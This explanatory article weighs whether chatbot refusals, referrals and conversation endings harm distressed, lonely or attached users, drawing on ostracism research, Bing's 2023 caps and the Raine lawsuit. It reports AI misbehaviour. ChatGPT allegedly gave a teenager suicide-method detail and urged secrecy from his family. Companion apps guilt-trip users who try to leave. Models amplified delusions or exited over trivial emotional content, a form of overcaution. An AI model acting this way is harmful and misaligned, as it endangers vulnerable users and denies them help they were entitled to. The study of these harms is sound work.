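# Harm to vulnerable users when a chatbot ends or redirects a conversation

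## How chatbots end or redirect conversations, and which users may be hurt

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can decline to discuss a subject or refer the user to a crisis line, and some products can close a conversation so that the user can't send any more messages in it. Companies built these responses mainly as safety measures. But people also talk to these chatbots about grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a safety measure that breaks off such a conversation may hurt them. Researchers, clinicians and users disagree about how often this happens, how serious the harm is, and whether continuing the conversation would be better.

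Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe one such conversation. A user of the Chinese social network RedNote had been confiding in a chatbot and felt "100% unconditional empathy" from it. Signs of trauma and a risk of self-harm then triggered an automated safety warning. The warmth stopped, and the user came away distressed, isolated and disoriented. Ni and Yang give two examples of the fixed wording that systems use in these situations: "I can't continue this conversation", and an instruction to call 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Their case comes from a single anonymous post, so nobody can tell how the user would have fared if the chatbot had carried on.

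### From a change of subject to a closed chat

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked people what these interruptions are like. They surveyed 32 people in the United States who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had run into refusals, along with 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

The mildest form is a soft refusal, in which the chatbot changes the subject without openly declining. The reply looks like an ordinary answer, and the user can write anything next. One interviewee, a woman who manages a disability and spends much of her time with chatbots, had learned to spot the stock phrases in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She thought this approach was gentler for new users, but called it "camouflage" for regular users because it made it harder to work out what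 was happening.

In a hard refusal, the chatbot says plainly that it will not discuss something, often in fixed wording such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". The user can continue the chat, but not on that subject. A stronger form of refusal does not necessarily hurt more. The same woman felt shame the first time she received a hard refusal, but she came to prefer them because she could at least tell that something she had written had triggered a safety rule.

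A referral recommends a person or service outside the chat, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a friend. It often comes with a hard refusal. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and got a notice that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He could keep typing, but he felt that the chatbot was no longer on his side. One of the professionals thought that a bare crisis number could leave people feeling that "the AI is hanging up on them", although a referral does not by itself end the conversation.

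The provider can also switch the user to a more guarded model. In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some sensitive chats, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The company said that these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. The same conversation continues with a different model, and the user may notice only a change in tone. A ChatGPT user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed thought that one reply came from such a switch. She said she had been thinking aloud about ritual uses of a prayer when "suddenly the safety model pops up" and told her that it could not break curses.

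A timed block prevents the user from replying at all until it ends. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) describes Auren, a subscription app that runs on Claude and aims to help people grow. Auren's model can shut a user out of every chat for a period that it sets, up to a permanent ban. During that period, the user can do nothing inside the app. Permanent bans tend to follow only abuse or serious breaches of the terms of service.

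Conversation ending permanently closes one chat. In 2025, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 a tool for this and instructed it never to use the tool on someone in a mental health crisis. The ranking is loose at this end of the scale, because a permanent block on all chats takes away more than closing one. A user who can open a new chat straight away still has a chatbot, though it may no longer have access to what they told it before.

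A chatbot may also end a conversation without first refusing a request. Ensign and colleagues replayed real transcripts to several openly available models and gave each model a way to leave. In up to 13% of conversations, depending on the model and the method, the model left without having refused anything. A user in that situation would find the chat closed, with no earlier refusal to explain why.

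### Distressed, lonely and attached users

A user in acute distress may have very little time. The danger comes in the minutes and hours after the chat stops, so it matters a good deal whether the last message directed the user to help they can reach. One professional told Tang and colleagues that someone already hopeless or depressed would probably conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

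Ending a chat can leave a lonely user with nobody to talk to, and advice to call a friend does little for someone who has none. The woman with a disability said that losing ChatGPT would not fill her social calendar and that she would be "more alone and more sad". Ni and Yang worry particularly about people whose only outlet is a chatbot because of cost, stigma or social circumstances.

An attached user has formed a bond with the chatbot itself, and may also have plenty of friends. The loss can begin long before the conversation ends, when the chatbot's tone turns colder or its voice becomes unfamiliar, and starting a new chat doesn't help if the voice stays different. One man who had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend grew angry and sad when it would not continue, and said "I felt like I was losing a friend". Users who aren't attached can feel some of this too. Another interviewee regarded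 the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help him in an online quarrel.

These groups overlap, and it can be hard to place a person in just one. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. She had parents who saw her struggling, a close friend and a therapist, but none of them knew how bad things were. She does not fit the usual picture of a lonely person. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which played a therapist called Harry, in an exchange that runs to nearly 1,800 pages. If ChatGPT had ended the conversation, she would have lost the one place where she spoke openly, but if it had pressed her harder to confide in her therapist, somebody might have learned in time. Her death doesn't support either guess over the other, but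 a safeguard designed to identify only people without friends or family would have missed her.

### How many people this concerns

The most widely used counts come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which the company published on 27 October 2025.

| Signs in ChatGPT conversations | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
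| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI said these estimates were initial and might change materially. Because such conversations are so rare, a detector that catches a useful share of them will also flag some harmless conversations. One person can show several of the signs at once, so the rows do not add up to a total.

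Even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Using a rate from 2025, NPR calculated in August 2026 that 0.15% of 900 million weekly users is 1.35 million. The following month, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users at more than one billion, which would raise the figure to at least 1.5 million if the rate had stayed the same. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it has. MentalHealthBench does not update the rate. It consists of 1,215 synthetic conversations, and its mix of topics does not match how often those topics come up in ChatGPT, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes. A prevalence study by McBain and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in August 2026, uses public AI conversations. According to a summary by the medical site epocrates, the researchers want future counts to separate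 crisis conversations from clinical questions and from broad emotional use, since each needs different safeguards.

OpenAI's release covers distress and attachment but has no figure for loneliness. It also doesn't include the number of people counted who had a request refused or a chat closed, so the 1.5 million figure is only an upper limit on one kind of exposure and doesn't measure harm.

### Why designers want an exit

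The simplest reason for a chatbot to end a conversation is abuse. Some users insult a chatbot at length, and Auren's blocks are mostly for such users. Chatbots also end conversations over prohibited requests. Ensign and colleagues listed situations in which models leave conversations, including requests for help with hacking, fraud and physical harm. The physical harm category includes a question about the least painful way to injure oneself. A person at risk could ask exactly that question, so a system that treats it only as a prohibited request may shut out someone in a crisis.

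A newer motive for letting chatbots end conversations is model welfare, meaning the possible interests of an AI system, if it has any that matter morally. Ensign and colleagues note that a user can abuse a model intensely and the model must keep replying, even where it has stated a wish to leave. They see an exit as an easy precaution while nobody knows whether such systems have interests. Their results also show that the exit can be triggered inappropriately. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, left conversations over mental health concerns, messages in capital letters and even writer's block, saying it had difficulty with such emotional topics. Ensign and colleagues count these among the exits that developers should not reinforce. The conversations were replays with no live users, and a small model from 2024 is a poor guide to how a current product behaves. Still, the exits were set off by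 emotional intensity, which is common in messages from distressed users.

The remaining reason is persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from its trained assistant behaviour over a conversation. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so the tone and assumptions of that text can increasingly influence its replies as the conversation grows. In a long emotional exchange, the model may come to mirror despair or devotion that it would have responded to more steadily at the start. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was strengthening its safeguards so that they stay reliable in long conversations. Closing the chat or forcing the user to start a new one is a cruder remedy because it discards the accumulated text.

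### Bing Chat in 2023

Microsoft tried the crude remedy early. It opened its Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in February 2023, and within days the press reported strange and sometimes hostile replies. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could grow repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft suspected that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. It also suspected that the model sometimes reflected users' tone, which is an early description of drift.

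*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023) reported on 17 February that the company was considering capping conversations. A day later, according to *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (The Decoder, 2023), the cap was five messages a session and 50 a day, after which the user had to start over or wait.

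Bing could also end a conversation before the cap. Ensign and colleagues quote instructions for the model to stop responding and end the chat whenever it found itself in confrontation, stress or tension with the user. A separate automated classifier could also end the chat. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft's OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* reported that the words "feelings" and "Sydney", the chatbot's internal code name, were enough to stop it. In the reporter's own test, described in The Business Standard's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about 'feelings'*, the reporter thanked Bing for being cheerful, and Bing suggested a follow-up question about how it felt to be a search engine. When the reporter clicked on it, Bing replied, "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation". The reporter then asked, "Did I say something wrong?", and Bing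 returned several blank responses.

Users complained that the chatbot ended conversations too often. Ensign and colleagues attribute this to theNIL purpose of the endings, which was mainly to keep controversial output off the screen. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* acknowledged that testers also wanted their long chats back. Within days, the company raised the caps to six turns a session and 60 chats a day, and it planned to raise the daily cap to 100, according to Engadget's *Microsoft is already reversing some of the limits*. These users were trying out a search engine and mostly reported annoyance. The episode is good evidence that endings designed to control output will also interrupt harmless users, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the user is suicidal.

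### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about abrupt endings tend to treat three separate claims as one. One of these is that users feel rejected. Users' own accounts can establish that those users felt rejected, but not how common the feeling is.

Another possible harm is that a user's condition gets worse. A user may feel hurt for an evening without being worse off a week later, or deteriorate without ever blaming the chatbot. To find out whether ending a chat makes users worse, researchers would have to follow them over time and compare those whose chats ended with similar users whose chats continued, because someone already in crisis may get worse either way.

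The last possible harm is that users who are turned away move to less safe tools. Showing this requires evidence of both where they went and how the new tool handles a crisis. After refusals from ChatGPT, the woman who had asked about the prayer switched to Gemini, which "at least" could "guide me somehow". Her account gives no evidence that Gemini is less safe.

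## The case that an abrupt ending is itself a harm

Ni and Yang argue that feeling rejected by a chatbot can worsen a vulnerable user's condition. They call this Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm (ARSH) and define it as psychological harm that a chatbot causes by breaking off an emotional conversation because of a safety rule, especially without a transition or guided close. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the protective measure and adds to the user's existing trouble. Doctors call harm caused by a treatment "iatrogenic."

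In this argument, someone confides in a chatbot, gets warm replies, begins to feel safe and discloses more. Eventually they mention something that triggers a safety rule, such as self-harm, and the replies turn cold or stop. The user can't see the rule, only that the warmth ended just after they admitted the worst thing, so they conclude that they did something wrong or that even a machine would rather not hear it. They feel ashamed and alone, and the next time they need help they don't ask for it. This argument is strongest on timing. Because signs of distress trigger the rule, it tends to interrupt people just when they most want a steady response.

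Ni and Yang's support gets thinner towards the end of the chain.

| Step | What Ni and Yang offer for it |
|---|---|
| Confiding in a chatbot makes the user feel safe | Published accounts in which users call chatbots a sanctuary or a kind of therapist |
| A safety rule interrupts the conversation | Company policies, and tests in which chatbots handled ambiguous distress inconsistently |
| The user takes this as rejection | The RedNote post, and interviews in which users called refusals "arbitrary" and "unsettling" |
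| Isolation, helplessness or shame follows | The RedNote post for isolation and helplessness, and theory for shame |
| The user becomes less willing to seek help | A comparison with patients whom treatment has harmed |

The research behind that last comparison concerns programmes for substance use and a neurological disorder, so it shows only that treatment can put people off seeking care. Ni and Yang call their paper a viewpoint, describe the chain as a guide for research, and ask for long-term studies that separate the harm of a refusal from the user's existing vulnerability.

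ARSH also covers events that may affect users differently. Ni and Yang define it in terms of a conversation ending, but one of their examples is a referral to 988, which usually leaves the chat open. Evidence about closed chats may not apply to refusals and referrals, and vice versa.

The paper has not been peer reviewed. Ni and Yang submitted it to the journal *JMIR Mental Health* on 18 December 2025. The journal stopped considering it the next day without giving a reason, which could mean a rejection or a withdrawal. As of August 2026, the journal's preprint page had no link to a published version. Ni and Yang also posted the paper on a preprint server on 21 December. In the abstract there, they write that abrupt endings "can exacerbate distress", which is slightly bolder than "may increase distress" in the paper's own abstract. Ni and Yang disclose in the paper that Ni founded Symbiotic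 Future AI, a company that works on AI in education and mental health.

### Attachment and a history of rejection

Attachment theory gives one reason why the same refusal might barely trouble one user and badly hurt another. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed it to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. A frightened infant seeks out its caregiver and settles once the caregiver responds. Depending on what the caregiver does over many such episodes, the child comes to expect that other people will either be there or turn away. Ni and Yang draw on later researchers who traced these expectations into adult relationships, including those between therapists and clients.

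People in distress look for somebody safe. If whoever they turn to withdraws, they are still distressed and also have new evidence that others can't be relied on. Ni and Yang therefore expect sudden withdrawal to do the most harm to people with a history of rejection, trauma or depression.

Research on rejection sensitivity gives this prediction some support. *Ostracism* (Williams, 2007) reviews work by the psychologist Geraldine Downey and colleagues on how people who have been repeatedly rejected tend to expect rejection, see it where it may not exist and respond with hostility. In one experiment, internet chat partners abruptly indicated that they had no further interest in talking, and women who were highly sensitive to rejection judged those partners harshly. This is similar to a chatbot ending a conversation, but the experiment measured opinions of a stranger, which are very different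 from a worsening crisis.

The theory also applies better to some users than to others. A person who has relied on a chatbot for months may well treat it as a source of safety. Someone in acute distress who is using one for the first time has no such bond to lose, but may still need help urgently.

### How therapists are allowed to stop

Professional codes let therapists end treatment but restrict how they do it. Under section A.12 of the American Counseling Association's 2014 code of ethics, counselors may not abandon or neglect clients, and they must help arrange further treatment where a client needs it. Under section A.11, a counselor who lacks the competence to help a client should suggest suitable referrals and end the relationship, even if the client declines them.

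Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code also requires psychologists to prepare clients for the end of therapy and suggest other providers where appropriate, unless the actions of the client or an insurer make that impossible. Psychologists may end therapy when a client threatens or endangers them.

Ni and Yang point out that therapists regard a sudden ending with no transition as abandonment, because it can cause distress and mistrust. They distinguish this from a clinician's decision to restrict what a client can do during a crisis. In that case, the clinician acts to keep the client alive, explains the decision and stays involved. A chatbot that sends a fixed refusal does much less, even if the refusal includes a crisis line. The crisis line meets the codes' requirement to offer another source of help, but the chatbot hasn't prepared the user, and nobody checks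 whether they can use the number.

A chatbot has no professional duty of this kind, as Ni and Yang concede. It shares no treatment goals with the user, the user never gave informed consent to therapy, and no licensing board can discipline it. A therapist who abandons a client breaks a commitment that a general-purpose chatbot never made. The codes therefore can't show that a company wrongs someone by ending their chat.

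The case for ARSH needs less than that. Therapists are barred from abandoning clients partly because people are expected to suffer when someone they have confided in suddenly stops responding. Although the duty comes from the therapist's role, the suffering depends on what the client experienced, so a user who felt that a chatbot was helping might suffer in the same way even if the chatbot owed them nothing. Finding out whether users do suffer this way requires evidence about them, which a code of ethics doesn't provide.

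Most chatbot users can also open a new chat in seconds, whereas a client whose therapist drops them may wait months for another one. That may remove most of the harm for someone who mainly wanted an answer. A new chat helps less if it lacks the history that made the user feel understood, or if the same words trigger the same rule again.

The therapy comparison fits the loss of a whole service better than the end of one conversation, which is a smaller event. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, a peer-reviewed paper by Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), raises that concern about AI mental health programmes that stop abruptly.

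### Exclusion in a ball game

Psychologists have studied much smaller slights in the laboratory. Their standard test of ostracism, which means ignoring and excluding someone, is an online game called Cyberball. According to Williams, who helped to create it, experimenters tell each participant that they are playing catch with two or three other people over the internet as an exercise in mental visualisation, and that it doesn't matter who catches the ball. In reality a program controls the other players. Included participants get a fair share of the throws, while excluded participants get one or two at the start and then almost none. The game usually lasts 30 to 50 throws.

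People feel worse after being left out of a ball game for a few minutes. In Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*, Williams recalls an early experiment with 1,486 people from 62 countries. Excluded players reported less sense of belonging, lower self-esteem, less control over their lives and less meaning in life. They were also sad and angry.

*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 participants. The average gap between excluded and included players was more than 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical excluded player did worse than about nine in ten included players. Williams co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check.

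Williams and a colleague, Smith, also ran the test with text messages. Two people working for the experimenters exchanged texts with a participant, whom they had left alone in a room. For some participants, the replies stopped for eight minutes. PsyPost reports that those participants also had a lower sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaning. Texting is closer to using a chatbot than a ball game is, although the participants knew they were texting people.

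Zadro, Williams and Richardson tested whether that knowledge matters. In *How low can you go?* (2004), they tried to make exclusion so slight that it would stop hurting. Some participants were convinced they were playing against a computer. Exclusion still lowered their self-esteem and their sense of belonging, control and meaning, about as much as exclusion by people did. According to Williams, the same research found that participants were just as distressed when they thought the other players were following a script as when they thought the players were choosing freely.

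This is the best experimental answer to the objection that users know a chatbot is only software. Participants felt worse even though they knew that no person had rejected them. The failure to find a difference doesn't prove that exclusion by a computer hurts as much as exclusion by a person, but the case for ARSH requires only that exclusion by a computer hurts.

Exclusion by a computer does not always cause distress. Cyberball players are told to imagine the other players and their surroundings, which may lead them to picture a social scene even when the opponent is a computer. Williams describes a later experiment in which Law and Williams removed the human features and the instruction to visualise. Exclusion then caused no distress, except in participants who began to think of the game as having a will of its own. A chatbot that writes "I" and responds with sympathy gives users many more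 human cues than that game did. A plain notice from the provider, in a different voice, would give them fewer cues than the chatbot does.

The same research complicates the claim that vulnerable people suffer most. In the studies Williams reviewed, loneliness, social anxiety and low self-esteem did not increase the immediate distress of exclusion. He suggested that exclusion hurts nearly everyone at first, and that personality matters more afterwards, when people interpret what happened and try to cope. Hartgerink and colleagues later found that circumstances could change both immediate and later reactions, and they called the support for his view tenuous. If Williams is right about the timing, though, measuring how users feel in the first minute after a refusal could miss most of the difference between vulnerable users and others.

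### Rejection by robots

Nash, Lea and colleagues (2018), in *The bionic blues*, later replaced the imaginary players with a human-sized robot that played Connect 4 with participants. After the game, the robot told some players that it would like to see them again and told others that it would not. A third group heard nothing about a future meeting. The rejected players had lower self-esteem than both other groups, while the accepted players had no higher self-esteem than those who heard nothing. This suggests that the rejection itself lowered self-esteem, rather than the lack of a compliment.

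A machine's explicit statement that it doesn't want to continue is quite close to a hard refusal. Nash and colleagues also found that rejection did not make people more negative about robots in general. If chatbot users react the same way, a company that tracks only whether people still like its product could miss the harm.

In *Excluded by Robots*, Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used two robots with almost no human features. One looked like a desk lamp and the other was a ball rolling on a dome. Each of the 36 participants sat at a table with both robots and played a physical version of Cyberball for about five minutes. The robots included 12 participants equally, gave another 12 most of the throws, and threw to each of the remaining 12 only four times out of 39.

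The excluded participants were in a worse mood than the others and felt less belonging, control and meaning, but their self-esteem was not significantly lower than that of the people who had an equal share. Eleven of the 12 described being left out, and one wondered, "maybe I did something wrong", which is the self-blame that Ni and Yang's chain predicts. Others were surprised to have any feelings about it, including a woman who tried to persuade herself that these were only robots, "but I noticed that I was feeling things". The groups of 12 were small, and two robots passing a ball to each other look like a clique, which a single chatbot doesn't.

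In *Beyond Attention*, Arlinghaus, Ashok and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how people interpret what a machine does. They recruited 35 international students in Germany for what they presented as job interview training. The students stood in groups of five while a humanoid robot called Ameca chose whom to question. Feelings of exclusion rose sharply once a student received less than about 11% of the robot's attention, compared with an equal share of 20%.

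Students whom the robot neglected had a weaker sense that it recognised them or that they mattered, and feeling ignored statistically accounted for this difference. Once Arlinghaus and colleagues controlled for that feeling, the robot's actual behaviour had no significant effect of its own. The total effect on mood was not significant either. The group was small and the robot's attention varied on its own rather than by random assignment, so these findings are only correlations.

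The students mostly attributed their treatment to where they had been standing. Arlinghaus and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people attributed exclusion by a robot to technical limits or programming instead of rejection, which may soften the effect. This matters for chatbots because they can explain a refusal to the user. A clear statement that a rule applies to everyone leaves less room for self-blame than "I'm not able to discuss this." But such an explanation may not help, because a harmless explanation did not help people in the Cyberball experiment with scripted players.

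People in these experiments knew they were dealing with machines, and they reacted without having to believe that the lamp had feelings or that the computer had singled them out. A user can likewise know that a chatbot has no duty of care and still feel dropped by it. However, none of the experiments involved a chatbot that the person had confided in, which is the situation Ni and Yang describe.

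### From a hurt feeling to a worsening crisis

Laboratory exclusion is brief and mild by design. Erel and colleagues explained the set-up to participants afterwards, let them try the friendlier versions of the game and made sure they left in good spirits. Hartgerink and colleagues point out that experimenters can't ethically exclude someone for months to see whether they become depressed. The large effect in their analysis therefore reflects how people felt and behaved within a single session, and it may not last.

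The mildness could also mean that the experiments understate the problem. A user who has just disclosed a trauma, or has confided in a chatbot for months, has more to lose than a student who misses a few throws in a ball game. Unlike the student, the user gets no explanation afterwards, and nobody checks that they are all right. But the user also has options the student lacked, including a new chat and perhaps a crisis line. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

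Williams reports that long-term exclusion appears to wear down people's ability to cope and lead to depression and helplessness. If that carries over to chatbots, the users most at risk would be those who are refused repeatedly and have few people to talk to. A single abrupt ending gives less reason to expect lasting harm.

Ostracism research gives little support to the last link in Ni and Yang's chain, where the user stops seeking help. In the studies that Williams reviews, some excluded people become more helpful and cooperative, apparently to win back acceptance, while others turn aggressive, shut down emotionally or try to get away. He suggests that people who mainly feel a loss of belonging try to reconnect, and that people who mainly feel powerless or invisible are more likely to lash out. A user whom a chatbot has just refused might withdraw and tell nobody, which is the only response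 in Ni and Yang's chain, but might also phone a friend or argue with the chatbot.

The comparison group is another problem. Included participants got something harmless, such as more throws of a ball or a robot that said it wanted to play again. A suicidal user whose chat continues may get good support, or may get replies that deepen their despair or describe suicide methods. The experiments give good reason to think that a sudden stop can hurt, but they can't show whether such a user would be safer if the chatbot kept talking.

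## The case that a firm stop can protect a vulnerable user

Some people think a distressed user is often safer once the chatbot stops. A chatbot that keeps talking can make a user more dependent on it, agree with their delusions or help them plan a suicide. On this view, a company that can detect such a conversation should end it, even if that hurts the user.

James O'Donnell argued in *Why AI should be able to "hang up" on you* (MIT Technology Review, October 2025) that companies should cut some users off, as one safety tool among others. He wrote that chatbots almost never stop talking to anyone, and that their endless, agreeable text can feed delusions and worsen a mental health crisis. He cited cases that psychiatrists at King's College London had gathered, in which people came to believe that AI characters were real or that an AI had chosen them as a messiah. Companies prefer to redirect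 these conversations, but O'Donnell thought users could get around redirection too easily.

The main objection in his article came from Giada Pistilli, then chief ethicist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She warned that if a user already depends on a chatbot or has an extreme bond with it, stopping the conversation can also be dangerous. She suggested that a company might still end a conversation when the model encourages the user to shun people in their life or when it detects delusional themes. But users in those conversations are also likely to be strongly attached, so her warning applies to the same cases where she thought a stop might make sense.

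Continuing a conversation could be harmful if, as Dohnány and colleagues argue, a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases can reinforce each other in a loop. In their account, the user's unhealthy beliefs harden, the user feels closer to the chatbot, and the user becomes more isolated. If they are right, an isolated user has fewer people to question what the chatbot tells them, and the company running the chatbot may be the only party able to break the loop.

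Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes a Stanford study that looked for these spirals in 19 people's real conversations with chatbots. It reports that the chatbots amplified users' distorted beliefs and that some users went on to take dangerous actions. The participants had reported being harmed, so their transcripts help explain how conversations go wrong but can't show how often they do. The researchers didn't test whether ending the conversations helped users recover.

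### What the Raine family alleges

The best-known argument for a firm stop comes from a lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant and never ended or paused a conversation with him. No court has tested these allegations at trial.

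| | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|
| Average use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours a day |
| Messages exchanged at the peak | More than 650 a day |
| Mentions of suicide | 213 by Adam, 1,275 by ChatGPT |
| Messages that OpenAI's system flagged for self-harm | 377, of which 23 scored above 90% confidence |
| Flagged messages per week | 2 or 3 in December 2024, more than 20 by April 2025 |

The count of ChatGPT's mentions is limited evidence, because it doesn't separate encouragement from warnings or crisis messages. The Raines' account of what ChatGPT said is more damaging. They allege that it gave Adam detailed information about suicide methods, sometimes alongside crisis resources, and kept inviting him to continue. They also allege that it drew him away from his family, telling him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see" and advising him against opening up to his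 mother. When he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

If that account is accurate, the chatbot stayed in the conversation but discouraged Adam from seeking help. Anyone who argues that a company should never leave a suicidal user alone has to consider that the chatbot itself may be isolating the user.

The Raines argue that OpenAI knew enough to act. Its software had scored Adam's messages for months, and its memory feature had recorded that he was 16 and called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". But they also report that the software gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, hours before his death. An automatic stop that relied on that score alone would not have triggered, though one that took account of his earlier messages could have triggered months before.

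The Raines argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because they say ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text and then stops the conversation. In one of their examples, ChatGPT declines to provide the full text of a book. In another, it declines to make an image of a public figure and offers to help with something else. Neither refusal closed the chat, so the examples are good evidence that OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse a subject firmly, but weaker evidence that it had a working way to close a chat.

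The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 22 October, adds a history of OpenAI's instructions to its models. The family alleges that ChatGPT originally refused outright to answer questions about self-harm, with replies such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction to give users a space to feel "heard and understood" and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead.

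The Raines say the company made these changes to keep people using ChatGPT. A designer who feared abandoning people in distress might have written the same instruction about not quitting, so the wording alone doesn't show the motive. The Raines also say Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. His distress was growing over the same months, which makes it hard to tell how much the February change contributed to the increase.

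### The remedy they ask for

Besides damages, the Raines ask the court for an injunction requiring "automatic conversation-termination when self-harm or suicide methods are discussed". This could cover only discussion of methods, or any discussion of self-harm. Another passage of the complaint asks for termination "for self-harm content", which favours the broader reading. A user who asked how to hurt themselves would lose the chat under either reading, but the broader one might also end the chat for a user who admitted to having hurt themselves last year and wanted to talk about it.

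The amended complaint keeps this demand and two related ones, which would require OpenAI to build refusals to questions about suicide methods that users can't bypass, and to tell parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. The Raines also write that OpenAI could have prevented Adam's death by "automatically ending and escalating dangerous chats". They therefore want the chat to end and someone to be alerted. That is easier to arrange for a 16-year-old who lives with his parents than for an adult who lives alone and has named no one to contact.

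### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but said Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, quoting NBC News, reports that the company also blamed his "misuse" of the product.

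The two sides agree on some of the facts. The Raines' original complaint quotes Adam saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and it acknowledges that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources. The two sides disagree about what OpenAI should have done after that. If ChatGPT did point him to help more than 100 times, that suggests referrals were not enough while the same conversations carried on. But given his long history, no one can say that ending the chats would have saved him.

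OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can become less effective in long conversations, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*.

In February 2026 a California court ordered the coordination of twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among them, and the San Francisco Superior Court is handling them together. One early dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", and traditional product liability law does not cover services. If the judge agrees with OpenAI, the families could lose their design defect claims before anyone decides whether the lack of a shutdown was a defect.

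That outcome was still open late in 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes families who are learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Eight state attorneys general also announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

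### Companies that don't want users to leave

Companies also have a commercial incentive to let conversations continue when they should stop them. Many companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, all of which tend to grow when people stay longer.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three real-world datasets, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell. People who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say goodbye, and the rate passed 50% in the longest conversations. The users who announce that they are leaving therefore tend to be the most engaged, and their goodbye gives the app a chance to respond.

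De Freitas and colleagues then tested six popular apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. In 1,200 chats, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges with the companion. In 37% of cases, the companion replied with one of six manipulative tactics, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. One example of the style is "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave". The paper's abstract refers to "real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real. The chats were short and staged, so the 37% may not match what longer-term users receive.

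In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made participants feel manipulated and more inclined to abandon the app, so the company risks losing users too.

The study gives good reason not to let a company that profits from continued use decide alone when a conversation should stop. It is less informative about general-purpose chatbots, which De Freitas and colleagues deliberately excluded. It also concerns people who wanted to leave. An app wrongs them by trying to keep them, and the remedy is to let them go. Whether a company should cut off someone who wants to stay is a separate question, and both practices might well harm a lonely user.

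### What California and China require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, bars operators from running a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

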